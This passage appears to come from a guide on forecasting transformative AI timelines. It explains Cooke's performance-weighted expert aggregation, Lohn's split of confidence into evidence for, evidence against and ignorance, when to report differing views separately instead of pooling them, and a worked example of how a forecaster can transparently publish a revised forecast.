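The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving a middle estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The method scores their calibration, which is how well the results match the stated probabilities, so about 18 of 20 answers should fall inside the ranges. It also scores information, which is how narrow the ranges are, because anyone could be right by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

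Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.2 for information, and another scores 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.6 and 0.2, so the first expert gets 75% of the weight. The second gets 25%, despite giving more precise estimates, because those estimates were wrong too often.

The method works best when the seed questions closely resemble the real one, and no such questions exist for timeline forecasts. Questions about benchmark scores resolve quickly, but they mainly test knowledge of AI models. An economist who did badly on them could lose all influence over the forecast of how automation affects growth, the subject the economist knows best. One good AI model can also determine the answers to many of these questions at once, and people who forecast accurately one year ahead may not do so twenty years ahead.

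A forecaster could still use performance weights for separate parts of a forecast. Chip engineers could answer seed questions about factory openings, and economists could answer questions about business investment. Each group's scores would then affect only the part of the forecast that its questions cover. For the final step, from better AI to a transformed world, equal weights are easier to defend than weights based on an irrelevant test.

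### When to report the views separately

A blended forecast can hide how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, which is what a reader most needs to know. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Those sides suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the unseen sides. That range comes from ignorance about the die, not from the randomness of the roll.

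Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: evidence for the event, evidence against it, and ignorance. "Belief" is the first part, and "Plausibility" is the first part plus ignorance. Suppose two people both give a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by 2035.

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied the question for years | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 45% | 55% |
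| Has barely looked at it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 5% | 95% |

These two people give the same probability, but a good new study should move the second person much further. People who give very different probabilities can also have the same amount of evidence for catastrophe. Lohn shows that this could be true of sceptics at 0.1% and concerned experts at 25%, who would then differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Nobody asked either group about this, so it is only a possibility. If it is true, they should be arguing about safeguards and obstacles instead of how AI might take over.

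The approach has serious limits, some of which Lohn acknowledges. The rules for combining these figures can give strange and varied results, and experts have had less practice with these figures than with probabilities. Lohn's formula for turning them back into a probability divides the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it, so someone with one scrap of evidence for the event and none against would be 100% certain. A decision-maker also still has to choose what to do, and a Plausibility of 95% is little help in deciding how much to spend. Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against, are useful even without the arithmetic.

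Forecasters should publish separate views when a combined forecast would match nobody's view or hide a choice. If insiders expect AI to transform the world around 2032 and outsiders around 2090, the average is 2061, a date neither group expects. Views should also stay separate when the groups have defined the event differently, when reasonable pooling rules give very different answers, or when a decision depends on which group is right. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 20%, and one group says 45% and the other 5%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, which supports the precaution, but averaging the log odds gives 17%, which does not. The person responsible for the decision should see both original estimates, because otherwise the choice of formula would determine the decision.

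A funder dividing a budget among many projects may still need one number. The forecaster can provide one by blending the different views, as long as the original views appear next to it.

### What to publish

Readers can check a revision only if they can see the previous forecast, what changed it and by how much. In the example below, the forecaster has the reviews described earlier and has also asked a panel of five outsiders who didn't write reviews for a probability. If the forecaster updated on a reviewer's objection and then averaged in the same reviewer's number, that person's opinion would count twice.

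| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2035, at least one leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones |
| Independent impression | 70%, written down before reading any reviews |
| Predictions about the reviews | Most reviewers object: 60% likely if the claim is true, 80% if it is false |
| After the reviews | 64%, because most objected |
| Outside panel | 40% |
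| Weights | 60% own view, 40% panel, chosen before seeing the panel's answer |
| Revised view | 54%, a simple weighted average |
| Effect of other weights | 52% with equal weights, 58% with three-quarters on own view |
| Sources deferred to | Chip supply figures from a named industry analyst, not checked |
| Unresolved objections | Two reviewers think slow experiments will hold back automated research. If they are right, the forecaster's own 64% falls to 45% |

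The forecaster should keep the 70% forecast on record after replacing it, so that anyone who later combines several people's forecasts can use it. The forecaster should take the unresolved objections from the objection log.

In 2022, Simon and Vasco found Karnofsky's forecast consistent with his sources, but recommended that he explain how much weight he had given each one, in numbers or in words. Rough weights are enough. If he had written "mostly the survey and bio anchors, with a little from the historical base rate", a reader who distrusts bio anchors could work out roughly how far to move the forecast.

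People who mention a timeline in conversation can do the same in a sentence. One of Clarke's sample answers comes from someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into bio anchors, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept the report's assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. Clarke also included an answer for people who have no view of their own and don't know whom to trust.
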